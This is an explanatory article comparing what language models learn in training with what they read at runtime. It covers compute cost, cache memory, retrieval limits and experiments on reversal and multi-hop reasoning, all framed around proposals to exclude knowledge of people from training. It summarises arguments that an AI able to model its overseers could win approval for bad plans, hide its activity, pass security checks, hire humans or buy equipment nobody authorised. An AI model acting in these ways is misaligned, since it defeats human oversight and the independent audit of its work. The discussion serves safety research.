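# Knowledge an AI model picks up while running compared with knowledge learned in training: cost, depth, limits and what they mean for safety

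## Two ways a model can know something, and why safety may depend on the difference

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes a continuation one token at a time. A token is about three quarters of an English word. When the model answers a question correctly, it may have learned the relevant fact in training, months earlier, or it may have just read it in a document, a search result or a database reply.

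Engineers care about this difference because they have to choose between training a model on their company's documents and giving it the documents with every question. Several safety researchers have proposed making advanced AI safer by keeping certain subjects, above all human beings, out of its training. The difference matters to them because a system that can look things up may be able to acquire that knowledge anyway.

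### How knowledge gets into the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it continues a text. A small model has tens of millions of them, and the largest have a trillion or more. Developers set these numbers mainly in pretraining, the long first round of training on a very large collection of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next token of a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the real token and shifts the weights slightly to make the real token more likely. After training on enough sentences about hot steel, weights that predict such sentences well also let the model state on request that steel expands when heated, even though nobody entered that fact. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training on chosen data, such as engineering reports or sample answers by experts.

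Knowledge in the weights is what a model learned in training and can use without finding it in its input. Papers call this parametric knowledge, because the weights are the model's parameters. Exactly where it is stored is still a research question. Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey of memory in AI models, set out two main hypotheses. One is that facts sit in the feed-forward layers, which work somewhat like a lookup table that matches patterns in the text to likely next words. The other is that the attention layers, which carry information from one place in the text to another, matter more. Under either hypothesis, removing a fact is not as simple as deleting a paragraph from a file. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, another survey, judge knowledge in the weights harder to inspect, correct and remove than knowledge in an outside store.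 That is a reason to keep unwanted knowledge out of the weights from the start.

### How knowledge gets into the context

The context is the text a model has as input while it answers, including the user's question, the conversation so far and any attached files. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. Knowledge in context is whatever the model can use because the text is in its context.

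Text can enter the context in several ways. A user can paste in a document. In retrieval, a search program finds passages in a collection or on the web and adds them to the context. A model can also call a tool by writing a request, such as a database query, which the surrounding software runs before adding the result to the context. All of this happens at runtime, when a trained model is in use and its weights are normally fixed. Reading a manual therefore changes what the model writes next but not its weights.

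When a session ends, the context normally disappears, and the next session starts with the same weights and an empty context. Developers can partly make up for this by adding a memory, usually a file or database where the software saves notes and later retrieves them. Han and colleagues distinguish memory from both retrieval and a long context window. A memory system has to select what to store, when to update it and what to delete, and a product can have a search tool and a very long context window without doing any of that reliably. A saved note also has no effect until the software puts it back into the context, so it still counts as knowledge in context. Some designs write new lessons into the weights instead, which amounts to further training.

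Jia and colleagues compare the weights to the neocortex, where the brain slowly builds up general knowledge, and retrieval to the hippocampus, which quickly records particular events. The comparison is useful but limited, because in people much of what the hippocampus records passes into the neocortex over time. An ordinary model in use has no such step, so its weights stay the same even if it reads the same manual a thousand times.

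### The proposal to leave people out

The safety proposal is to build a domain-restricted system, one that knows a technical field thoroughly but knows little about people and the institutions they run. Such a system might design bridges or drugs while lacking much of what it would need to deceive its operators. The most direct method is training-time exclusion, in which developers remove the chosen material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

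An early version appears in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital, a wiki with many entries on AI alignment. A "genie" here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. A behaviorist genie would understand material objects and technology extremely well, but would model minds only in some approved, simplified form. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, named the general idea and pointed out an obvious problem with it, that most facts are linked to many others. An AI built to predict everything in the world well except the contents of one person's basement would probably end up with something that was not technically a model of the basement but served the same purpose. He allowed that a practical exclusion might only have to be good enough.

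Kumar and Garrabrant made a fuller argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They asked safety researchers to put more effort into systems without "human models", meaning learned models of what people approve of, or of how people think and behave. Their main example is a mass transit plan for a new city. The designers run an advanced system on made-up city data, then on stranger made-up data, and each time the plans look sensible and come with supporting evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the designers should now go ahead and build depends on how much the system knows about the people judging its plans. If it knows about transit and nothing about people, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, it may have found a plan that is better at winning approval than at serving passengers.

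Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidate plans are good, and that inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved plan is good is then 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If the system knows enough about the inspectors to get 60% of its bad plans approved, that chance falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, even though the inspectors are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as the loss of an independent audit, and compare it to a pupil who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They concede that leaving out human models does not solve the problem entirely, because designers who keep rejecting and rebuilding a system will also drift towards one that fools them, though under weaker selection pressure.

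Their other main argument is that a bug that makes the system pursue the wrong thing is likely to do more damage if the system's knowledge is about people. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write. A system with a good idea of what humans overlook can much more easily hide its activity or get past a security check.

They openly acknowledge the drawbacks of keeping knowledge of people out of a machine. A transit system is for people, so it is hard even to describe the task of designing one without telling the machine something about them, and abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever wrote them. It is also unclear how a superb theorem prover would help improve the world if it had no information about what people want. They did not present the arguments as decisive.

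The STEM AI proposal of 2020 is more specific. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internal workings, to check that it was not reasoning about anything outside that sandbox. The hope is for a powerful problem solver that is far less able to trick people. The proposal has two known weaknesses: the model could still build another model without the same restrictions, and it could do little to help with research on aligning other AI systems, which requires thinking about humans. The inspection matters here because a model trained only on technical problems could still leave the sandbox while running, for example by looking up contract law.

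Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that an AI escapes human control only if it combines goals, a range of possible actions, and intelligence, in which they include knowledge. Weakening any one of these reduces the risk, and training on a limited dataset for a specific task weakens intelligence. They prefer a design that removes the goals, but they think people might operate narrow systems safely if the limits on capability are strict enough, preferably with each system's actions also confined to its field. They warn that several narrow systems could still collude.

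Very small systems of this kind already exist. In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) describe Mini-Enedina, a language model with 37.5 million weights that they trained only to analyze beams under a standard theory of bending. They intend it to be incompetent at everything else. They mainly want reliability, meaning fewer confident errors in safety-critical calculations. Mini-Enedina is too narrow to test the present worry, because a model trained only on beam calculations probably couldn't make sense of a purchasing manual, while the much more capable systems that worry safety researchers could.

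### From people to institutions

Kumar and Garrabrant write about human minds and preferences, not companies, markets or public bodies, so adding these to the excluded material needs its own justification. The best one is probably that an uncontrolled system would have to act through institutions to accomplish much. Bengio and colleagues suppose that a rogue AI which still depended on human labour could pay individuals or companies to carry out tasks for it. To do that, it would need some knowledge of how to open an account, agree a contract and get an invoice approved.

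The step also makes the proposal harder to defend. Much of what makes a person easy to fool is unwritten, but the rules for forming a company are in a statute, and a firm writes down its purchasing procedure so that newcomers can follow it. Of the knowledge a cautious developer might leave out, these rules and procedures are some of the easiest to look up.

### A turbine designer that has to order a part

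Suppose developers want a model to design gas turbines. They train it on thermodynamics, metallurgy, stress analysis and manufacturing methods, with enough ordinary English to follow instructions, but leave out text on procurement, contracts and company law. Traces of these subjects remain, much as Yudkowsky would have predicted, because an engineering standard for castings will mention suppliers, inspections and rejected batches. The model becomes good at designing turbine blades. Then a user asks it to order forty nickel-alloy blade castings from an outside foundry.

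The model can specify the alloy and the tolerances, but it has never learned how a quotation differs from an order, who in the firm may commit money, or when the risk of damage in transit passes from the foundry to the buyer. So the user attaches the firm's purchasing manual, a retrieval system finds the foundry's terms of sale, and a web search finds a guide to contract law. The model reads all this and drafts an order.

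The order is harmless, but a system could use the same knowledge to buy equipment nobody had authorised. If reading a few hundred pages makes the turbine model as capable at procurement as a model with that knowledge in its weights, excluding the knowledge from training adds no safety once the model can get the documents. The proposal therefore depends on friction, meaning the extra time, money, steps and errors that come with acquiring knowledge at runtime instead of having it in the weights. Some critics conclude that runtime access makes exclusion pointless, while experiments with filtered training data address whether exclusion removes the knowledge in the first place.

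### What "worse" could mean

Learning by reading while running could be worse than learning in training in four separate ways, and knowing about one tells us little about the others. For example, reading might take little compute but give the model only a shallow understanding, or it might give a thorough understanding that the model soon loses.

**Is it slower or more expensive?** A model that learned about procurement in training can start drafting at once. The turbine model first has to search, select documents and process perhaps a hundred thousand tokens, and it may have to do so again next week. Training also costs money, but developers pay for it once and spread the cost over every later use, so which is cheaper depends on how often the knowledge is needed. The expense matters for safety only if it is large enough to be an obstacle.

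**Is knowledge from reading shallower?** Any competent reader can repeat a contract's clause on late delivery, but an experienced buyer also notices if the clause is unusual or if a needed one is missing. Researchers often measure how much reading helps a model by asking it the same questions without the relevant text (a closed-book test) and with it (an open-book test). A higher open-book score shows that the text helped, but finding out whether the model now handles the subject as well as one trained on it requires training a second model on the same material and comparing the two.

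**Is it harder to combine with other knowledge?** Suppose the terms of sale allow the foundry to ship castings with "minor deviations", and the grain size in one batch is slightly off. Whether the firm must accept the batch depends on what counts as minor under the contract and on what that grain size does to a blade at high temperature. Researchers call a question that requires combining two or more facts a multi-hop question. Here one fact is in the context and the other is in the weights, and a model could have both but fail to combine them.

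Knowledge a model picks up while running is limited in amount and duration. The context window caps how much the turbine model can read at once, and the company law of a single country would fill many shelves, so something has to select the relevant part before the model knows what is relevant. A dispute with a foundry can also run for months, and unless the software saves notes, whatever the model worked out about the foundry's habits in March is gone by April. Even a saved note may preserve a conclusion without the reasons for it. A model that learned procurement in training can use everything it learned about the subject in every session, and nobody has to decide in advance which pages it will need.

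## What it costs to read knowledge each time instead of storing it

Almost everything a language model does is multiplication and addition, so the simplest way to compare reading with training is to count these operations.

### Counting the operations

When a model processes a token, it uses each of its weights in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with N weights therefore needs about 2N operations per token, and about 2NT to read a text of T tokens.

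Training on a text takes about three times as much computation as reading it. The software first runs the model forward, as it does when reading, which takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of weights. It then works backward through the model to calculate how each weight should change. This backward pass adds about 4N because it needs two rounds of multiplication, one for the weights and one for the signals that travel between layers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the total as 6N per token, a figure engineers still use for rough estimates.

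N counts only the weights used to process a given token. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many parallel blocks. The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has a backbone of 552 billion weights but uses only 16 billion per token when writing and 8 billion when reading.

The 2N rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones in the attention layers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* puts this at 2 × layers × length × width operations per token, where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. The work per token grows with the text's length, so the work for the whole text grows with the square of its length. This hardly matters for short texts. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* estimates that attention takes more work than the rest of the model only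 when the text is longer than eight times the width, or about 64,000 tokens for a large model. That estimate counts comparisons in both directions. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, points out that language models only look backward, which halves the work. The crossover is therefore closer to 130,000 tokens.

### The turbine designer's bill

Suppose the turbine model has 100 billion active weights, 80 layers and a width of 8,192. The library on purchasing and contract law contains 2 million tokens, about 1.5 million words, and the model has to read 50,000 of those tokens for a typical order.

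Reading for one order takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁴ = 10¹⁶ operations. Attention adds about a third to that, which the rest of this example mostly leaves out. Training once on the whole library takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10⁶ = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, as much as reading for 120 orders. If the firm expects to place more than 120 orders, training seems to take less computation.

One pass is rarely enough, however, because models learn facts reliably only after training on them many times in varied wording. With 100 restatements of the library, training takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations and the break-even point rises to 12,000 orders. If the model writes the restatements, that takes another 2N operations per token, and the break-even point rises to 16,000. A firm that places ten orders a week would reach 120 orders in three months and 12,000 in 23 years. A developer whose model serves thousands of firms might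 reach 12,000 in a day.

The DeepSeek design favors reading even more. If training runs every token through all 16 billion active weights while reading uses only 8 billion, training on a token takes six times as much compute as reading it, and every break-even point doubles.

The break-even point matters to a firm that wants to save money, but much less to someone worried about a single unauthorised order, because a system would have to read the material only once to place it. Reading it once takes about one twelve-thousandth of the computation that training would have taken. Leaving procurement knowledge out of the weights therefore adds computation mainly for the people who use the system for procurement every day.

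### Memory while the model works

Reading also takes up memory. For every token, each layer computes a key, which later tokens use to judge whether the earlier one is relevant, and a value, which holds the content they take from it. The software keeps these in a key-value cache so that it does not have to process the whole text again each time the model writes a token. The size of the cache per token is

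2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for the key and the value, and heads are units within a layer that run attention in parallel. With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, this comes to 327,680 bytes per token, or about 16 GB for the 50,000 tokens of one order. Five such orders at once would fill 80 GB before counting the weights.

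These dimensions are realistic for a slightly older model. *KV Cache Sizing*, a guide from the storage company MinIO, gives the same ones for Llama-3.1-70B, which came out in 2024. Its 64 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values, so the cache is one-eighth the size it would be if each head had its own set.

Designers have since cut the cache much further. Assuming 2 bytes per number, Sebastian Raschka calculates that each token adds 144 KiB to the cache in Qwen3 8B, about 81 KiB in Mistral Large 4, under 10 KiB in DeepSeek V4-Pro and just over 3 KiB in DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The DeepSeek models merge neighbouring tokens into a single entry, and V4.1-Flash also lets many layers share one cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a lower figure of 890 bytes per token, because the model stores most of these numbers in about half a byte each. At that rate the 50,000 tokens take about 45 MB, apart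 from a small store for the most recent text.

The same designs keep attention from taking up most of the computation. For each token, the model attends to only a selection of earlier entries, so going from a context of 4,000 tokens to one of a million increases the computation needed to write a token by only a quarter in V4.1-Flash. In the conventional turbine model, reading a million tokens at once would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, more than a training pass over the entire library. Most of those operations would be for attention.

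### Reading once and keeping the result

A firm that sends many similar requests does not have to pay for the model to process the same text every time. Prompt caching saves the key-value cache after the first reading and loads it for the next request. DeepSeek's software keeps these caches on disk or in ordinary server memory.

This works only if the new input begins with exactly the same text, since each cache entry depends on everything before it. It therefore suits a purchasing manual that always comes first, but usually not passages that a search program picks afresh for each order.

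The model can also save by summarising the library. It reads all of it once, in pieces, and writes itself a short guide to consult from then on. Han and colleagues treat this compression as a normal part of maintaining a memory. Unlike a cache, a summary loses information, and a later order may depend on something the model left out.

The table shows how each method affects the turbine example, leaving out attention. The caching row assumes that 45,000 of the 50,000 tokens are the same every time. The summary is 10,000 tokens long.

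| Method | Operations once | Operations per order | Break-even with one training pass | Break-even with 100 restatements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything afresh | none | 10¹⁶ | 120 orders | 12,000 orders |
| Cache the repeated part | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | about 1,200 orders | about 120,000 orders |
| Read a summary | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 400 orders | about 60,000 orders |

The caching row is too favorable because it omits the work of computing attention over the 45,000 saved tokens for each new token. Including that work lowers the row's last figure from 120,000 to about 74,000.

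### Seconds and dollars

How long these operations take depends on the speed a chip reaches in practice, which is well below its advertised maximum. The research group EleutherAI advises that anyone getting less than 115 trillion operations per second from an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, probably has something set up wrong. At that spe, a single chip needs about a minute and a half to do the reading for one order, about three hours for one training pass over the library, and twelve days to train on 100 restatements. Developers spread such work over many chips, which shortens the wait without changing the total computation. V4.1-Flash, with 8 billion active weights, would do the reading for one order in seven seconds on one A100. A person reading 250 words a minute would need two and a half hours.

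If we assume a chip rents for $2 an hour, reading for one order costs about 5 cents, the single training pass about $6 and the 100 restatements about $580. These sums are small, so other costs probably matter more. An engineer who prepares the training text and checks that the model hasn't become worse at turbines will cost more than $580. The specially trained model also needs its own 200 GB or so of memory, while the original model can serve every customer and read different documents for each.

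The number of operations is a poor guide to how long a model takes to write, because the chip has to fetch the whole cache from memory for each new token. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, a news article from August 2026, lists an output speed of about 123 tokens per second for a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a 1,000-token order would take about eight seconds to write. The research group Epoch AI now rates chips by memory and communication as well as raw arithmetic. By this measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

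Prices are also falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost of a given score fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, answering 75% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

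The 13-fold figure is an average over different rates. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 7- to 10-fold per year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The price of a new level of performance drops 75-fold per year at first and 4.7-fold per year two years later. Earlier estimates varied even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of 10- to 1,000-fold per year and another of about 3-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems.

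None of these benchmarks involves reading a long purchasing manual, so the rate may not apply here. If it did hold for the turbine designer, the 5 cents would fall to less than half a cent in a year and to a few hundredths of a cent in two. Training is getting cheaper too, so the break-even points may not move much. But a few cents' worth of computing is already a weak obstacle and will soon be a negligible one.

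### How much fits in the weights and in the window

Capacity is a stronger argument for storing knowledge. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much knowledge a model can store by training models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Because they had drawn these facts at random, they could calculate the minimum number of bits a model must have stored to recall them as accurately as it did.

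Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight across a wide range of sizes and shapes, provided each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li think is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Other estimates are somewhat higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits and cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a very large public database, would take about a trillion weights.

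By a rough estimate, the turbine firm's library would take up little space in the model's weights. Allen-Zhu and Li put Wikipedia and the textbooks at about 20 billion words, which works out at less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. If the library is about as dense, its 1.5 million words contain roughly a million bits. At 1 bit per weight, storing them would take a million of the model's 100 billion weights, or 2 MB. In the conventional design, the cache for a single order takes up 16 GB and covers only a fortieth of the library.

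*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and its successor both describe context windows of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, which is too small for even this modest library. By the same rough measure, a full window holds half a million bits of knowledge, and the weights could hold 400,000 times as much.

This comparison probably overstates how efficiently weights store knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts of the form "this person, birth date, this day", and a rule of contract law with four exceptions is harder to express that way. Their models' capacity for useful facts also fell by a factor of 20 when the training data contained seven tokens of junk for every useful one and each useful fact appeared 100 times. More exposures reduced this drop, and so did a marker at the start of each useful passage. This is mildly encouraging for training-time exclusion, because a few remarks about suppliers scattered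 through engineering standards may leave little behind in the weights.

### When the library is larger than the window

Many search programs that choose passages for a model use embeddings. A neural network turns each passage and the query into a vector, a list of d numbers. The program then returns the k passages whose vectors best match the query's.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that d limits which combinations of passages such a program can find. Take n passages, and suppose that any set of k of them might be the right answer to some query. Suppose too that every right passage has to outscore every wrong one by at least 2γ, where vectors have length 1 and scores run from −1 to 1. Then

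d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k passages from n. The proof is a packing argument. Each set of passages needs its own query vector, and the margin forces any two of these vectors to lie at least 2γ apart. One can therefore draw a ball of radius γ around each without any overlap. All the balls fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ, and comparing volumes shows that there is room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

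The proved limit would not restrict the turbine firm's searches. Its library divides into 10,000 passages of 200 tokens each, and with γ = 0.1 the formula requires only 33 dimensions to return any set of 10 passages and 233 to return any set of 100. Web-scale search typically uses up to about 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have around 4,096. The limit becomes serious for huge collections and broad queries, since returning any set of 1,000 passages from a billion takes at least 6,177 dimensions.

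Real search programs fall far short of the limit the formula sets. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of people's likes and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct answers. The best embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct answers into their top 100 results. In a small version with only 46 descriptions, the best model put fewer than 60% of the correct answers in its top two. A keyword search did almost perfectly on the original test, but its score on the small version fell by nearly 90% when the researchers replaced the items with synonyms. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro got every answer right when given all 46 descriptions and all 1,000 queries at once.

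Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the mathematics. Weller and colleagues found that training an embedding model on similar examples hardly helped. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which training for the task closed much of the gap on LIMIT. It also proves a sharper result about queries that combine several conditions, each of which a document can meet in more than one way, such as a buyer's query for terms that cover castings or forgings and also deal with delay or defects. For one family of such queries, the size of a single vector has to grow exponentially with the number of conditions, while a method that keeps many vectors per document needs only polynomial growth. On the paper's test of 50,000 shop products, multi-vector models scored 2 to 10 times as high as single-vector ones before task-specific training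 and about twice as high after it.

So search can miss a clause the turbine model needs and give no sign that it did, and extra computing will not always fix this. But these limits apply to one kind of search in one attempt. A model that can rephrase its query, also search by keyword, or read the whole contract can get around them.

### One measure for both

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) proposes measuring the value of knowledge by the number of bits it saves on later questions. This gives a single figure, which operations, bytes and passages do not add up to. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, the answer takes −log₂ p bits to encode. Suppose the turbine model initially gives the right answer about who bears the risk of damage in transit a probability of 1/8, so the answer takes 3 bits. If the model gives that answer a probability of 1/2 after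 reading the foundry's terms, the answer takes 1 bit, and reading has saved 2. The same method can score a fine-tuned model on the same question.

Chlon and Huang prove that the average saving always splits into three parts, wherever the knowledge is:

saving = bits stored about the question + prior repair − decoding loss

The stored bits are the information in the context or the new weights that bears on the question. Prior repair is the gain from learning what answers generally look like, which even an uninformative text can provide. Decoding loss is how far the model's answer falls short of the best one it could have given from the stored bits.

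From this they derive a ceiling on how many bits each method can save. Apart from prior repair, a context cannot save more bits than the text in its window contains about the question, and fine-tuning cannot save more than it writes into the weights. If one method's measured saving exceeds the other's ceiling, the first method is better, and there is no need to try the second. They tested this with a transformer of about 104,000 weights on small regression problems. When all the examples fitted in the window, reading them beat fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits. When they didn't, reading stopped improving, and fine-tuning overtook it at 128 examples for a window of 8 and at 256 for a window of 16. The ceilings were enough to identify the better method in 25 of 64 comparisons between reading and fine-tuning, and were correct in all 25.

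Using the ceilings requires knowing exactly how much information the examples contain, which is feasible for designed problems but not for a purchasing manual. For ordinary cases, Chlon and Huang offer a statistical test that compares the two methods on new questions until one is clearly ahead. One trial used it to compare how well an in-context learner and a conventionally trained model predicted the pressure on aircraft wing sections. The in-context learner did better with few example designs, but the trained model did better every time with 128.

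Their experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, shows that counting operations doesn't measure how well a model uses what it reads. They gave it four passages of Shakespeare, which fitted easily in its window, and compared the result with fine-tuning it on the same passages. On new passages, the fine-tuned version saved 0.35 to 0.55 bits more per token. Since the window had held the whole text, the difference had to come from decoding loss: GPT-2 made poorer use of the text than it could have. Current models are much better at using what they read, but an operation count would not show whether they have the same weakness. The turbine model uses 10¹⁶ operations to process the foundry's terms whether it detects the missing clause on late delivery or just copies the terms into the order.

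## The same facts placed in the weights or in the context: controlled experiments

GPT-2 made better use of Shakespeare after training on the text than with the text in its context. Larger models mostly do better with the material in context, at least when it is a small collection of facts.

To compare knowledge in the weights with knowledge in the context fairly, researchers usually have to invent the facts. If a model has a statute in its context and answers a question about contract law, nobody can tell how much of the answer came from the statute and how much from pretraining. Researchers can fine-tune one copy of a model on invented facts, put the same facts in another copy's context, and ask both copies the same questions. They mostly fine-tune because pretraining a large model again for every test would cost too much.

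### Facts in reverse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about made-up celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The name always came before the description for some celebrities and after it for others.

When questions followed the order of the training sentences, the largest GPT-3 gave the right description for a name 50% of the time and the right name for a description 96.7% of the time. When the questions reversed the order, its accuracy fell to 0% and 0.1%, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. But when the statement was in its prompt, the same model reversed it correctly every time, and a version with 350 million weights did so at least 96% of the time.

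This is probably because a model in training only predicts forward, so a sentence that starts with Daphne Barrington trains it to go from the name to the film but not from the film to the name. When the sentence is in the context, the attention layers can match the film in the question to the film in the sentence and pick out the name beside it. A turbine model fine-tuned on "Form P7 authorises purchases above $50,000" might therefore be able to describe the form but fail to name it when a user asks how to get a $60,000 purchase approved.

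Pretraining seems to have the same weakness. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about real celebrities, it named the celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This result is less certain because they could not check what GPT-4 had trained on, and its developer may have taught it not to discuss private individuals.

The test with made-up celebrities was also uneven, because the fine-tuned model had to distinguish between dozens of people, while the prompt contained the one relevant statement.

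### An animal kingdom in nonsense words

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, removed that advantage by putting the whole set of celebrities into the context of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model still got nearly all the reversals right. The fine-tuned version got almost none, because it always picked names that had come at the end of a training sentence.

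Lampinen and colleagues also built datasets out of nonsense words. One had a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and another had 69 syllogisms, in which two statements together imply a third. The largest described 110 categories of animals and objects. Its structure came from the real world, but they replaced every noun, verb and adjective, so dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". They spread these facts over 2,200 short articles written a little like Wikipedia entries.

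Some questions only reworded a fact, and others reversed it ("abmes include gruds") or required a syllogism (gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, so gruds are rony). The hardest were about categories for which the articles stated only the larger category they belonged to, so the model had to infer everything else. Each wrong answer was true of something else in the hierarchy, which made the right answer hard to guess from the words alone.

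Models did better overall when they read the facts in context than when they were fine-tuned on them. The advantage was clear for reversals and syllogisms, small for reworded facts and minimal for the hardest questions. Fine-tuned models still beat chance on reversals here, which they had not done in the celebrity test. The facts in this experiment supported each other. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings has another reason to class them as birds. Purchasing rules are also connected, so the celebrity test probably exaggerates how badly a model would do after training on them.

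Two details limit the result. Lampinen and colleagues gave the model only a random eighth of the 2,200 articles, about 275, because the articles overlapped and longer contexts caused interference. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on some questions, including the syllogisms, with the material in context than after fine-tuning.

Unfamiliar words also made reading harder. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model's accuracy in context dropped considerably. This may matter for a domain-restricted system. To a turbine model that has never learned contract law, "indemnity" and "consideration" might not mean much more than "rony".

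Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by having a model read the whole dataset and write out rewordings, reversals and other inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on this larger dataset did as well as putting the dataset in the context on many of the tests, and better on some. The original articles already implied all of these inferences, but the fine-tuned model could use them only after a model had written them out. Developers who use this method have to guess in advance what kinds of inference people will need.

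### Joining two facts

A model that orders castings has to combine facts, such as what the contract counts as a minor deviation and how a given grain size affects a blade. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested the simplest case, which is combining two facts. They invented 693 pairs of linked facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and then asked models where Russ's spouse was born.

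They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the two facts in separate documents, with 30 wordings of each. They also trained the models on the combined question for 450 of the pairs and tested them on the other 243. The models learned the individual facts and could usually answer the combined question if they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

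The order in which layers store facts doesn't seem to explain the failure. Text passes through the layers in sequence, so if Hay's birthplace is stored in earlier layers than Russ's marriage, the model would retrieve Hay's name too late to look up the birthplace. But if facts landed in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training early layers on marriages and later ones on birthplaces, and accuracy didn't improve. They suspect that the model learns "Hay" in a form it can give as an answer but can't use to look up another fact.

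Llama 3 8B could combine the two facts without writing out steps when both had been in the same training document. It could also do this without fine-tuning when both facts were in its prompt among ten unrelated pairs.

The model also had some success when only one of the facts was new. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught it the favorite programming languages of fictional people, then asked who had created those languages, which it could know from pretraining. Across 17 such sets of facts, it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly. It knew more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so it would have scored about 64% if it had always combined the facts it knew.

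Facts from pretraining can therefore be easier to combine than facts from fine-tuning, but they are not always. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) tested 41 models on pairs of real facts. To rule out memorised answers, it excluded every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. The best models combined about 80% of the pairs for which they could recall both facts when the linking item was a country, as in "the national anthem of the country where this university is", but only 5 or 6% when it was a year, as in "the Nobel laureate in the year this person was born".

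### Longer chains

The most direct comparison with recent models is *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026). It uses chains of one to six linked facts from Wikidata. For example, "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" has two links. The chains draw on 30 relations that each have only one answer, such as father, founder or birth year. Chains with shortcuts, such as a direct Wikidata connection between two items that should be several links apart, were removed, leaving 200 chains of each length.

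Three open-weight models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered the questions with written reasoning switched off. To test knowledge in the weights, Detkov and colleagues gave each model only the question. They counted a chain of facts only if the model could answer every link separately, so any failure came from combining the facts.

To test knowledge in context, the researchers put the facts in the prompt under invented names, so the model could not rely on what it had learned in training. They also mixed in sixteen decoy chains with the same relations. If the answer was a birth year, the prompt contained seventeen of them, and the model had to follow the chain from its start to pick the right one.

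With two links, all three models got 100% of the chains right when the facts were in the context, but only 37–64% when the facts were in the weights. With three links, they got at least 94% right from context. With four or more links, accuracy from the weights was 12% or less.

The models also failed on long chains when the facts were in the context. Kimi's accuracy fell from 99% with three links to 81% with four, 58% with five and 29% with six. DeepSeek was no better than chance by five links, and Nemotron by six.

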